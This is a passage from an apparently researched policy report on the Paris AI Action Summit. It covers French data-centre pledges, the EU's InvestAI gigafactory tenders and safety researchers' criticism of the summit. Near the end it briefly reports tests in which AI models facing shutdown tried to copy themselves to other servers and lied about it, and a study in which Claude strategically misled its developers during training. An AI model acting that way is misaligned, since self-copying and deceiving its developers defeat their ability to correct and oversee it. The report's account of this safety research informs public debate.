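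The think tank's more ambitious target was for France to have 16 per cent of the world's AI computing power by 2030. This would require 20 GW and between €250 billion and €300 billion, more than twice the sum Macron had announced. The think tank describes 16 per cent as proportional to France's weight in the world economy, but France accounts for only about 3 per cent of that economy, and 16 per cent is much closer to the share of the whole EU. France could therefore fall well short of the target and still have a larger share of AI computing power than of the world economy.

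The smaller target of 5 to 6 GW is a fairer test. The think tank's figures imply €12.5 billion to €15 billion per gigawatt, or about €63 billion to €90 billion in total. The full €109 billion would cover this, and even the firmer €74 billion might. The date is harder to meet than the cost, because most of the large French projects will not be finished by 2028.

### How the state helps

The French state mainly offers investors land, electricity and speed. Officials look for sites with enough space, a strong grid connection nearby and a local population likely to accept a data centre, so that investors do not have to start from scratch. Macron offered 35 such sites in February 2025. By January 2026 there were 63, and developers had secured 26 of them, according to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026).

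Five of the 63 are "fast track" sites, where a data centre could get more than 700 MW of power within three to four years. They are Fouju and Montereau, near Paris, and Escaudain, Le Bosquel and the port of Dunkirk, in the north. A task force of officials from the economy ministry, the investment agency Business France and the grid operator RTE was helping 52 companies find sites and grid connections.

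The third part of the offer is faster permits. The government planned to classify data centres as "projects of major national interest", which would cut planning approval from 18 months to nine, according to RAISE Summit, a technology event. Parliament also passed a general law, dated 14 April 2026, to simplify procedures for business.

Even if the faster approvals save nine months, an average French data centre would still take more than four years to build. The current average is five years, according to Institut Choiseul's *Les data centers* (2025), a briefing by a think tank that wants more data centres. Institut Choiseul blames cumbersome procedures, but developers have to wait three or four years for full power even on the fast-track sites. For the largest projects, the grid is therefore likely to delay construction at least as much as the paperwork.

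### Progress in the first year

On 13 January 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, told deputies that 75 per cent of the twelve main projects from the summit had secured their sites (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026, hearing transcript). Two weeks later her ministry reported more cautiously that more than 75 per cent of 13 developers had secured a site "or were in the process" of doing so. Its count included companies that had made their announcements after the summit.

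According to the ministry, developers were looking for 28.6 GW of power in total and had secured both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid for 5.8 GW, about a fifth. The 5.8 GW happens to match the think tank's minimum target for 2028, but a commitment to connect a site doesn't mean a data centre is operating there, and some of the capacity may serve ordinary cloud customers. The ministry measured its progress in sites, companies and gigawatts, and gave no total for money spent.

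### The large projects by late 2026

**The Emirati-backed campus** is the furthest along of the big projects. It was first planned at about 1 GW, and in the months after the summit it became a 1.4 GW joint venture between MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia. In June 2026 the partners raised the target to as much as 3 GW across more than one site, according to Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026), the government's brochure for that year's investor meeting. The government listed the first site, at Fouju, as under construction. The partners were about to choose a second site, which would cost about €7.5 billion.

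The costs are difficult to reconcile. The partners have said the 1.4 GW campus at Fouju will cost €50 billion. If the second site supplied the other 1.6 GW for €7.5 billion, it would cost less than a seventh as much per gigawatt. More likely, the €7.5 billion covers only a first stage, or only the buildings. The Fouju campus also still faces local opposition and legal challenges, which have grown since the spring.

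By June 2026, **Brookfield** had increased its Paris pledge by €10 billion, to up to €30 billion. The money would go to a large AI site at Cambrai and a new one at Escaudain, which Brookfield obtained through a government selection process. Data4, a French data-centre company that Brookfield bought in 2023, is to build the Escaudain site. Choose France expects 1,000 construction jobs there "once this project is launched", so building had not started in June.

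**Fluidstack** pledged €10 billion, 9 per cent of the headline total, for one of the world's largest AI supercomputers, which was to run on French nuclear power and be working by 2026. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the company had abandoned the project, but did not explain why. The schedule was implausible from the beginning, as Fluidstack signed in February 2025 and had less than two years to do what normally takes five.

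**Mistral** came to the summit planning to launch Europe's largest supercomputer, but its project is less visible than those of Brookfield and Fluidstack, which had stated prices. Its clearest progress on computing power has since come from the MGX campus, where it is a partner. The partnership could give Mistral access to far more chips than it could afford alone, but it would have to share control with an Emirati fund, a French public bank and its main chip supplier.

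Brookfield's extra €10 billion exactly replaces the €10 billion lost from Fluidstack, so the pledges still total €109 billion. But France may not get that much investment in data centres, because large investors sometimes drop even subsidised projects. Bloomberg cites GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker whose planned French investment never progressed despite substantial subsidies.

The 2027 presidential election adds to the uncertainty, because Macron cannot run for a third term and most of the construction will happen under his successor. Polls suggest that the far-right National Rally will reach the run-off. The party has supported faster permits for data centres, but investors do not know how it would treat foreign companies if it won.

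Investment announcements have continued despite this. Data centres were again the main focus of digital investments at a Choose France event in November 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026).

### SoftBank's separate €75 billion

In June 2026 SoftBank, one of Stargate's backers, pledged up to €75 billion for 5 GW of AI data centres in France. The pledge came almost 16 months after the Paris summit and is not part of the €109 billion.

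SoftBank's firmer commitment is an initial €45 billion for 3.1 GW of capacity by 2031, at Dunkirk, Le Bosquel and Bouchain in northern France. It expects to create about 8,600 construction jobs and 900 permanent ones. It also plans to work with Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, on a Dunkirk factory for prefabricated data-centre modules, which would add another 350 jobs. The remaining €30 billion would go to other sites in France. Bloomberg said it was unknown whether SoftBank could finance its many AI commitments.

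Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* gives the official total for that week's meeting as €93 billion, from 71 projects. But Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, gives more than €110 billion for AI and data centres alone. The totals probably differ because some pledges were stated as "up to" a maximum amount. The maximum amounts for SoftBank, Brookfield's increase, the second MGX site and three smaller data-centre projects add up to €109.5 billion, which is more than the official total for every industry, so the government must have counted some of them at less than their maximum.

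Adding the €93 billion to the €109 billion would also be wrong, because the later figure includes medicines, warehouses and an esports tournament. The second MGX site may also be part of the Emirati pledge of 2025, in which case the total would count the same money twice.

The pledges are not even measured in the same way. Dividing each amount by the planned capacity gives very different results.

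| Project | Pledge | Capacity | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX campus at Fouju | €50 billion | 1.4 GW | €36 billion |
| Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, at Béthune | €8 billion | 0.24 GW | €33 billion |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €15 billion |
| Verne and Ardian, near Paris | Up to €5 billion | 0.5 GW | €10 billion |
| Phoenix Group, French sites | Up to €4 billion | 0.5 GW | €8 billion |

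The fourfold difference in price between data centre projects probably reflects what each one includes. The expensive projects probably include the chips, which cost more than the building, while the cheaper ones mainly cover land, buildings, power and cooling, with tenants supplying their own computers. A larger pledge may therefore mean more spending on Nvidia chips, with no more construction in France. Planned capacity in gigawatts is a better measure than euros of how much France is getting.

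### The auditors and parliament

The Cour des comptes was mostly favourable in its November 2025 report. It described the €109 billion as an acceleration of private investment, almost all for data centres and computing, and wanted the government to build on it. The auditors did most of their research between March and May 2025, so they were praising the announcement rather than its results.

They supported private funding largely because they saw no alternative. The state could not pay for AI's data centres and computing power alone, and it had fallen short of even its own much smaller spending plans. It had planned to commit €520 million a year to AI from 2023 to 2025, but committed about €280 million a year. The auditors found that the amounts announced for the next phase were far lower still.

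The most useful part of the auditors' report is about access to supercomputers. Until now, the French state has owned supercomputers and let companies use them, but in future private investors will own the largest machines, sometimes with public support. The auditors wanted the government to decide on what terms researchers, public bodies and other companies could use them. Otherwise France could host plenty of computing power that its own universities cannot use.

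Members of parliament were more critical, though their criticisms differed. At the January hearing Stéphane Travert, who chaired the committee, asked whether the French strategy was credible when the state had spent only €2.5 billion since 2018. Le Hénanff replied that the state had got things started but could not pay for everything, and cited the €109 billion. That answer is fair for data centres but weaker for training and research, which private investors in data centres are unlikely to fund.

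In the Senate report *L'entreprise 5.0*, Michallet and Garnier (2026) identified a more basic failure: nobody was in charge of the national AI strategy between July 2025, when the coordinator left, and March 2026, when the next one arrived. They found this surprising for a national priority. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from July 2026, the right-wing deputy Valentin (2026) contrasted the gap with the government's claims and asked which decisions the vacancy had delayed. The post was empty for eight of the first 13 months after the summit, when the government was supposed to be turning announcements into projects. The task force kept working during the vacancy, so the harm to data centre projects may have been small.

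The two houses of parliament disagreed about the data centres themselves. A Senate committee saw attracting them as a matter of growth and sovereignty, and wanted stable rules to reassure investors (summarised in Sénat, 2026). In March the Senate passed a first version of a bill on where companies may build them (Sénat, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données*, 2026). In July an inquiry in the Assemblée nationale reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the committee's.

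### Whether foreign-owned data centres bring sovereignty

French ministers often justify the data centres on grounds of "sovereignty", meaning that France can keep using important technology, and decide how to use it, without another country's permission. When Le Hénanff presented her ministry's figures in January 2026, she called the progress "a victory for our digital sovereignty".

Locating data centres in France does help with this, because French courts and inspectors can enter a building in Dunkirk, and its owner cannot move it abroad after a quarrel with the government. Institut Choiseul calls data centres "pillars" of French and European sovereignty for such reasons. A representative of an AI developer that earns about three quarters of its revenue in Europe compared AI to energy at the Assemblée nationale inquiry. The representative argued that AI turns electricity into a resource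 that a country needs to obtain cheaply and securely. A country that imports all its computing power could lose it in a crisis, as it could lose imported gas.

The inquiry was not convinced, and its rapporteur, the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, found that most of the data centres would benefit "hyperscalers", companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run cloud services on a very large scale (Chatelain (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*). A month earlier, the government had celebrated the arrival of "world-class hyperscalers" as a new milestone in its Choose France brochure.

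The companies already have a strong hold on the market. In *Data centers en France*, the journalist Kloetzli (2026) cites a European Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65 per cent of Europe's data centres by 2028. She calls the talk of digital sovereignty a smokescreen.

This matters mainly because of American law. American companies have to answer requests from their own federal authorities, and Chatelain did not think that existing legal and technical protections removed the risk to data in Europe. Her report also covers Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. After the United States sanctioned him, he lost his means of payment and American companies cut off his digital services, which they could have done even if the servers had been in Fouju.

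Ownership by other foreign investors is a smaller problem. Brookfield is Canadian, SoftBank is Japanese and MGX is Emirati, so France would not depend on owners from a single country. But Bloomberg expects the data centres to rely on American chips and cloud services whoever owns them. If the United States restricted exports, chips already in France would keep working, but their owners could not replace them with newer ones, and an AI data centre with old chips loses much of its value within a few years.

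Sovereignty therefore depends more on who controls the computing power than on who owns the data centre. France will gain some independence if MGX's campus gives Mistral the chips to train its models, even though the money is Emirati. If a French owner leases an entire data centre to Microsoft, France will gain tax revenue and a few hundred jobs, but its companies will depend on Microsoft as much as before.

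Some much smaller investments do more for control. SAP, a German software company, plans to spend about €100 million over three years on a "sovereign cloud" at three sites near Paris. It is seeking SecNumCloud certification, the French cybersecurity agency's label for cloud services, which requires protection from foreign laws. Foxconn of Taiwan and the French computer maker Bull plan to invest at least €120 million in a French supply chain for AI computers. Together, these investments would total less than 0.5 per cent of SoftBank's maximum investment.

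Chatelain wants to go much further, with public control over where companies build data centres and a moratorium on projects that do not meet "the imperative of sovereignty", according to her own summary of the inquiry. Data-centre companies have reserved nearly 15 GW of electrical capacity, equal to 24 per cent of France's installed nuclear power, according to *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's account of the inquiry. France can reasonably ask what it gets in return. But a strict sovereignty test could stop projects such as the MGX campus, which relies on foreign money and American chips and may still be Mistral's best chance of getting computing power on this scale.

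It would be more practical for the government to offer the best sites only to investors who reserve part of their computing power for French and European users, on terms fixed in advance. This would also answer the auditors' question about access. The government had the most to offer at the five fast-track sites, where an investor can get a huge amount of electricity unusually quickly. But by January 2026 three of the five already had a developer and officials were awarding the other two, so the condition would have to apply mainly to other sites, including the new ones that officials were still looking for.

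## The European Union's €200 billion InvestAI plan

Ursula von der Leyen presented InvestAI on the last day of the summit, immediately after Vance's speech. From the start, three quarters of the €200 billion she promised to "mobilise" was private investment, and the rest was public money.

### How the €200 billion adds up

The private part, €150 billion, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, which had launched the day before with more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral. Fortune (2025) reported that international investors had "earmarked" the money for AI opportunities in Europe over five years. Von der Leyen promised that European funds would "top up" this sum, so the Commission had to find the remaining €50 billion.

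General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) lists the private equity firms KKR, Blackstone, EQT, CVC and DST Global among the backers and describes the initiative's purposes as using AI in companies, funding start-ups and building infrastructure. Firms like these invest wherever they expect a good return, so they would probably have put some of the money into European AI anyway.

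The pledge also seems to have been conditional. In the launch text carried by Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the 'EU AI Champions Initiative'*, the passage on the money begins, "When Europe succeeds in creating". When the computing magazine Communications of the ACM later asked about progress, a spokeswoman for the initiative said investors "stand ready to activate €150 billion" but gave no details. EU officials declined to be interviewed. Without a breakdown, it is unclear how much of the money has been spent, or whether some of it also counts towards France's €109 billion.

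The Commission's €50 billion is not much clearer. The only part with a stated purpose was €20 billion for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training AI models. The fund for these was new, but its first money would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Governments could add money from their regional development funds, which also come from the EU budget. The Commission mentioned another €10 billion that the EU and its members were already spending on smaller "AI factories", but did not say whether this was part of the €50 billion.

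### What happened to the €20 billion fund

At the Paris summit, the Commission said it planned four gigafactories, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. It would support them with grants and equity stakes, and the EU budget would take on some of the risk to reassure private investors.

The plan had changed a good deal by 30 July 2026, when the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, invited companies to bid. It now calls for up to seven gigafactories, at a total cost of about €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that private investors would provide €20 billion of this, and the EU and national governments would contribute the remaining €10 billion.

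Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the EU and national governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running and pay for it over five years. Companies must raise all the money for construction themselves, but they can show lenders a guaranteed customer. This protects taxpayers if a project fails before it opens. It also gives companies less help when they need the most cash.

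The bidding has two categories, with chips counted in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer chip that does three times as much work counts as three H100s.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power, second phase | 120 MW | 150 MW |
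| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's money. Across all seven sites, the EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second. The first €1 billion is firm, but the second-phase money depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating when the call opened.

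Headlines such as Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) therefore made the public commitment look larger than it was. With the matching national money, the firm public commitment is about €2 billion, or 1 per cent of the sum von der Leyen announced in Paris. Some of the national share may also come from the EU, as a paper from the Council of the EU (2025) sets out how governments could use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, or money from its regional funds, for gigafactories.

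The EU can also pay no more than 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, which excludes building and running costs. A large site would need almost €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so a site at the lower end of that range could not receive the maximum.

### Who chooses the sites and who may use them

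Independent experts assess the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board ranks them and awards the contracts. National governments must commit their money in advance but have no part in the evaluation, according to EuroHPC JU's published Q&A on the scheme. This should make it harder for a government to steer a contract to a favoured company.

The company that leads a bid must be based in the EU and controlled by Europeans. Its partners may come from other countries, including any OECD member, so American firms can take part. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, had asked EuroHPC in March to exclude any group in which large non-European cloud companies held a dominant position. The rule on the lead company meets part of that request.

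The public buyers will receive a guaranteed share of computing time. At first, half of that share at the medium sites, and 60 per cent at the large ones, will take the form of a platform on which researchers and developers can train and adapt models. The rest will be ready-made AI services for public offices and small companies that have no AI specialists.

The owners can sell their remaining capacity to anyone who passes a security check, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These "anchor customers" may run their own services on the site without meeting the sovereignty conditions that apply to the gigafactory. A European start-up could therefore rent computing time from Microsoft in an EU-backed gigafactory.

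### A "CERN for AI"

Von der Leyen called the plan "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would let all European scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", develop the most advanced models. Governments fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from many countries share machines and publish their findings.

The gigafactories will have little in common with this. Private groups will own them and compete with one another for customers, under what EuroHPC calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". There is no common research programme, and users do not have to publish anything. Although the public buyers pool their money, they use it to buy a service.

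The difference matters most for training a very large model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If a public user needs that many at once, the owner has to provide them only "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". A university team could get plenty of computing time in small portions and still be unable to train the kind of model von der Leyen described.

### Delays and bids

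Companies were enthusiastic at first. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, and in September of that year von der Leyen called the private sector's response "overwhelming". But companies risked almost nothing by expressing interest, and the formal process has been slow.

- **December 2025:** the Commission and the European Investment Bank agreed that the bank would help turn proposals into projects investors could finance. The start of bidding had by then slipped to early 2026, as Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported.
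- **January 2026:** the EU adopted Regulation 2026/150, which gave EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories. It also allows a single project to have sites in several countries.
- **July 2026:** EuroHPC opened the bidding, five months after the earliest date it had planned, with a deadline of 12 November.
- **October 2026:** the deadline moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived.
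- **November 2026:** EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, but kept 3 December for the large ones.

The lack of bids in October was only a weak sign of trouble, since companies often submit complicated bids at the last moment and still had three weeks left. The November delay was a stronger sign, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes it to governments needing more time to approve their budgets and commit their share. Some of the public money was still not ready nearly two years after the Paris announcement.

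Several groups have said they will compete. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies are preparing a Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Polarise, a cloud company from Düsseldorf, plans to join a consortium (Polarise, 2026). Portugal is backing a site at the port of Sines with up to €200 million, enough to match the EU's first payment for a large site (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026). The head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce said German investors were watching the project but were worried about bureaucracy.

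France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. That would equal the EU's first payment for a medium site, or half the first payment for a large one.

EuroHPC had not chosen any gigafactories by the 3 December 2026 deadline for the large sites. It plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will then have up to 18 months to start operating. The first large sites could realistically open in mid-2028 if there are no further delays, and the medium ones will probably open later.

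### The promise to simplify the rules

Von der Leyen also answered Vance's complaint about European regulation. She defended the AI Act, saying it gave companies one set of rules instead of 27 national ones, but promised to cut red tape. On the same day, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation.

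The larger change came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
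|---|---|---|---|
| Used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

The Paris promise was one cause. Another was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and without them many companies would not have known exactly what to do. But for anyone turned down by a hiring program in the meantime, the simplification mostly means a longer wait for protection.

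The delay did not apply to the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which took effect as scheduled in August 2025. These duties include the part of the law closest to the Bletchley agenda, which requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models.

### Will it make Europe an "AI continent"?

The Commission said it aimed to make Europe an "AI continent", where any company could get the computing power to build the most advanced models. In July 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the gigafactories as "a strategic necessity". The Commission expects the gigafactories to more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 existing AI factories, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026).

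Doubling that network would help many universities and start-ups, but the network is small. A medium gigafactory could open with 25,000 H100 equivalents, barely more than the roughly 24,000 in Germany's existing JUPITER supercomputer. After the second phase, the seven sites together would need at least 930 MW, about two thirds of the 1.4 GW planned for the single private campus at Fouju. The Commission still describes each gigafactory as having at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips, but the tender requires 100,000 H100 equivalents, and only at the three large sites after they expand. Companies may build more but will get no extra EU money for it.

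The full €200 billion would be a more serious attempt to catch up. But even if the Champions' investors spent all €150 billion, that would be €30 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the five large technology companies invested in 2025. The European Court of Auditors criticised the Commission in 2024 for setting vague AI investment targets and monitoring the results poorly. InvestAI has the same weakness, because nobody can show whether the plan is on course without a published account of the private money.

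It is also unclear who will use the gigafactories. Open Future, a European think tank, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that European demand may be too small to support them at first, so they will probably depend on the American cloud companies whose dominance the plan is supposed to reduce. It also questions whether European developers need computing sites of this kind and size. The chips will be mostly American too, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU.

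EuroHPC anticipated some of these objections. It requires bidders to explain how they will attract more European customers over time, and expects them to have European-controlled software running within four years of opening. These conditions are useful, but a site owner with a large American customer and a bank loan to repay will have little reason to hurry. The public buyers would have more influence if they bought more of the computing time. In the first phase, they will pay €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year, for time at a large gigafactory that may cost €5 billion.

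## The safety researchers' criticism and the defenders' replies

Many of the people who had worked for the Bletchley and Seoul agreements left Paris disappointed. They objected to the summit's whole direction, including the investment plans its hosts were proudest of. The hosts and several AI companies replied that the old agenda had been too narrow and too gloomy, and that inaction was the greater risk for Europe.

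### The critics and what they wanted

The best-known complaint came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In a statement on Anthropic's website he thanked the French government for bringing people together, then called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda:

- **The balance of power.** Democracies should lead in AI, so that authoritarian countries cannot use it to dominate the world militarily. Amodei thought governments paid too little attention to the supply of chips and of the machines that make them.
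- **Security.** Terrorists might use a model to help make a weapon, or a powerful model might act in ways nobody intended. Amodei welcomed the companies' safety plans, but he wanted governments to enforce transparency about them and help outside evaluators measure the dangers.
- **Work.** AI could bring the largest change to the world's labour market in history. Governments should measure its effects and eventually make sure everyone benefits.

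Yoshua Bengio, who had spent the week presenting his report at side events, wrote on X that the major risks were close enough that leaders should take them much more seriously, and that "The summit missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

Before the summit, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, argued in AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025) that AI systems must come with such guarantees against mass harm to people. He called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

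The MIT physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in March 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. He called the statement "appeasing words that lack substance" (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*) and wanted the next summit to "reset the conversation". On 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had thanked Macron and Bouverot for their "clear focus on Action". According to CSIS, the institute nevertheless called on countries not to sign the statement, which it considered extremely vague and unambitious.

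The critics agreed that governments should do more about severe risks, but not on what they should do. Amodei wanted democracies to win a race that Tegmark's institute wanted to slow down. Transformer criticised France for not helping the United States and China reach an agreement. Amodei's first point implied tighter control over the chips that China needs, which a summit could hardly have pursued while also helping the two countries agree.

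Tegmark also thought countries had declined to sign the statement because it was weak, and Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, gave the BBC a similar explanation. This partly fits Britain, which complained that the statement neglected national security, but not the United States, whose officials objected to the passages on multilateralism and inclusion. Vance told the leaders in Paris that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety", so a stronger passage on severe risks would probably have given him another reason to refuse.

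### Whether there was time for other subjects

Amodei felt urgency because he expected AI systems to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", like a new state full of highly intelligent people, "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, warned around the time of the summit that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive within five years.

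Governments hold these summits about once a year, so if Amodei's earlier dates were right, only one or two remained after Paris before such systems arrived. Spending a summit mainly on other subjects would then have used up much of the time available to prepare.

Bouverot rejected the premise. She said that there was no evidence at present that an AI system could escape human control, and that the Bletchley summit had taken place during a science-fiction moment in the public debate. Transformer described her position a little more broadly, reporting that she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and saw "no evidence" for them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, similarly asked for policy based on "science, not science fiction", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025).

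This reply answers the argument directly, because governments have no reason to hurry if the danger is imaginary or decades away. But "no evidence" was too strong even in February 2025. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had put several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown. Some tried to copy themselves to another server and sometimes lied about it when questioned. Anthropic and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found that a version of Claude would strategically mislead its developers during training.

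These tests were artificial, and the attempts to escape failed. Bouverot could fairly have argued that the danger was not yet present, and Bengio's experts broadly agreed on that point. But they disagreed about the next several years, the period that worried Amodei. Wildeford considered France "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the report. Bengio favoured the precautionary principle, under which governments guard against a grave harm before scientists are certain of it.

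Another reply was that AI was already doing harm. In Context's *Q&A*, Bouverot warned that AI could quickly worsen the damage social media does to children, including low self-esteem and suicidal thoughts. That danger is serious and deserves a government's time, but it doesn't answer Amodei, because it has no bearing on how capable AI will be in two years or whether anyone will be able to control it.

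The defenders' reply is less convincing because governments can deal with more than one kind of harm at a time, and the Paris organisers had five tracks and six days. Bengio saw no conflict with their aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, which he fully supported. The summit also did not do much about present harms. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, works on ethics rather than extreme risks. He told Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms".

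### What happened to the promises from Seoul

The critics' best-documented complaint was that France had dropped unfinished work, above all the thresholds for severe risks that ministers had planned in Seoul. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British safety institute, told Transformer that the draft had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, called it a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul.

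*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present new security threats or their companies' safety frameworks had to arrange sessions at short notice in hotels around Paris.

Safety still had a place in the programme, under Guillaume Poupard's "trust" track, and the defenders could point to this. The track did useful work on cybersecurity but did not continue the work on thresholds, so it does not answer the complaint.

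Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and campaigners, made a more modest case. She told Axios she was confident that important safety discussions were taking place in Paris, even if the official results brought no tangible progress. She was probably right about the discussions, but the critics were asking what governments had done about the task they set themselves in Seoul, having already discussed these risks at Bletchley.

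The companies had a stronger reply, because they had kept working. In an article published before the summit, OpenAI (2025) listed what it had done since Seoul:

- It had published system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks, for five releases, including o1 and o3-mini.
- The American and British safety institutes had tested its o1 models under agreements with the company.
- It was revising its safety framework and planned to use what it learned in Paris.

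OpenAI also promised to keep meeting the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. That promise and the dozen frameworks companies had published by March 2025 show that the companies' part of the Seoul agreements survived.

The governments' part went less well. Thresholds matter because somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. Suppose a model gives a biology student some help with a dangerous virus, and the developer decides that this help falls just below the company's own limit. A government that disagreed could point to an agreed official threshold if there were one, but without it the government can only ask the company to reconsider. More frameworks from companies cannot fill this gap, because each company writes its own.

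Bouverot thought companies had already made enough commitments and wanted to make the existing ones work together. That was a reasonable priority in early 2025, when many of the frameworks were new and hard to compare. But the summit did not compare them, which weakens this defence.

### The statement's silence on severe risks

Russell's charge of negligence was about the text itself. He and several other critics were responding to the leaked draft, but the final version was almost the same. One AI governance expert told Transformer anonymously that governments should have declared that they intended to prepare for the possibility that companies could build AGI within a few years. Such a declaration would have cost no money and required no regulation, and the expert called its omission "inexcusably derelict".

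Some people thought the silence was the summit's main achievement. The eTrade for all commentary called the summit a success that brought "much-needed clarity to the global AI debate" and rebalanced it after Bletchley. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, went further in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He took the title from Tegmark's complaint that the process begun at Bletchley was "guillotined" in Paris.

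MacCarthy's argument is more careful than his title suggests. He thinks politicians adopted the vague term "AI safety" in 2023 because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them. The term let them reassure people who held those fears while working on more ordinary dangers. In his view, talk of extinction distracted from the "real and urgent risks" that models will help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, produce disinformation, or carry out cyberattacks. He wants public institutes to keep testing models for these risks before companies release them.

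The Paris statement covers only one of the three dangers MacCarthy lists, disinformation, and does not mention testing. This weakens his defence of the summit, because even if loss of control is ignored, as he argues it should be, the statement fails most of his own standards. His argument fits the British institute's change of name much better, since ministers said the new name would reflect its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

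Macron said more about these dangers than the summit text contained. On 11 February he told the leaders that governments needed a framework to stop anyone using AI for "mass control or destruction", and he called for security against cyber threats, according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). His negotiators could at least have proposed a sentence on these dangers, since he had raised them before dozens of leaders and China, India and France had all signed stronger language at Bletchley.

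The defenders could say that a wider agenda brings in more countries. A government that has no frontier AI company may see little point in a summit about frontier risks, but it has good reason to discuss access, jobs and languages. CSIS called the Paris declaration the most inclusive of the three summit declarations. But its comparison understates support for the safety agenda. For Seoul, it counts only the 11 signatories of the leaders' declaration and leaves out the larger group that signed the ministers' statement on severe risks.

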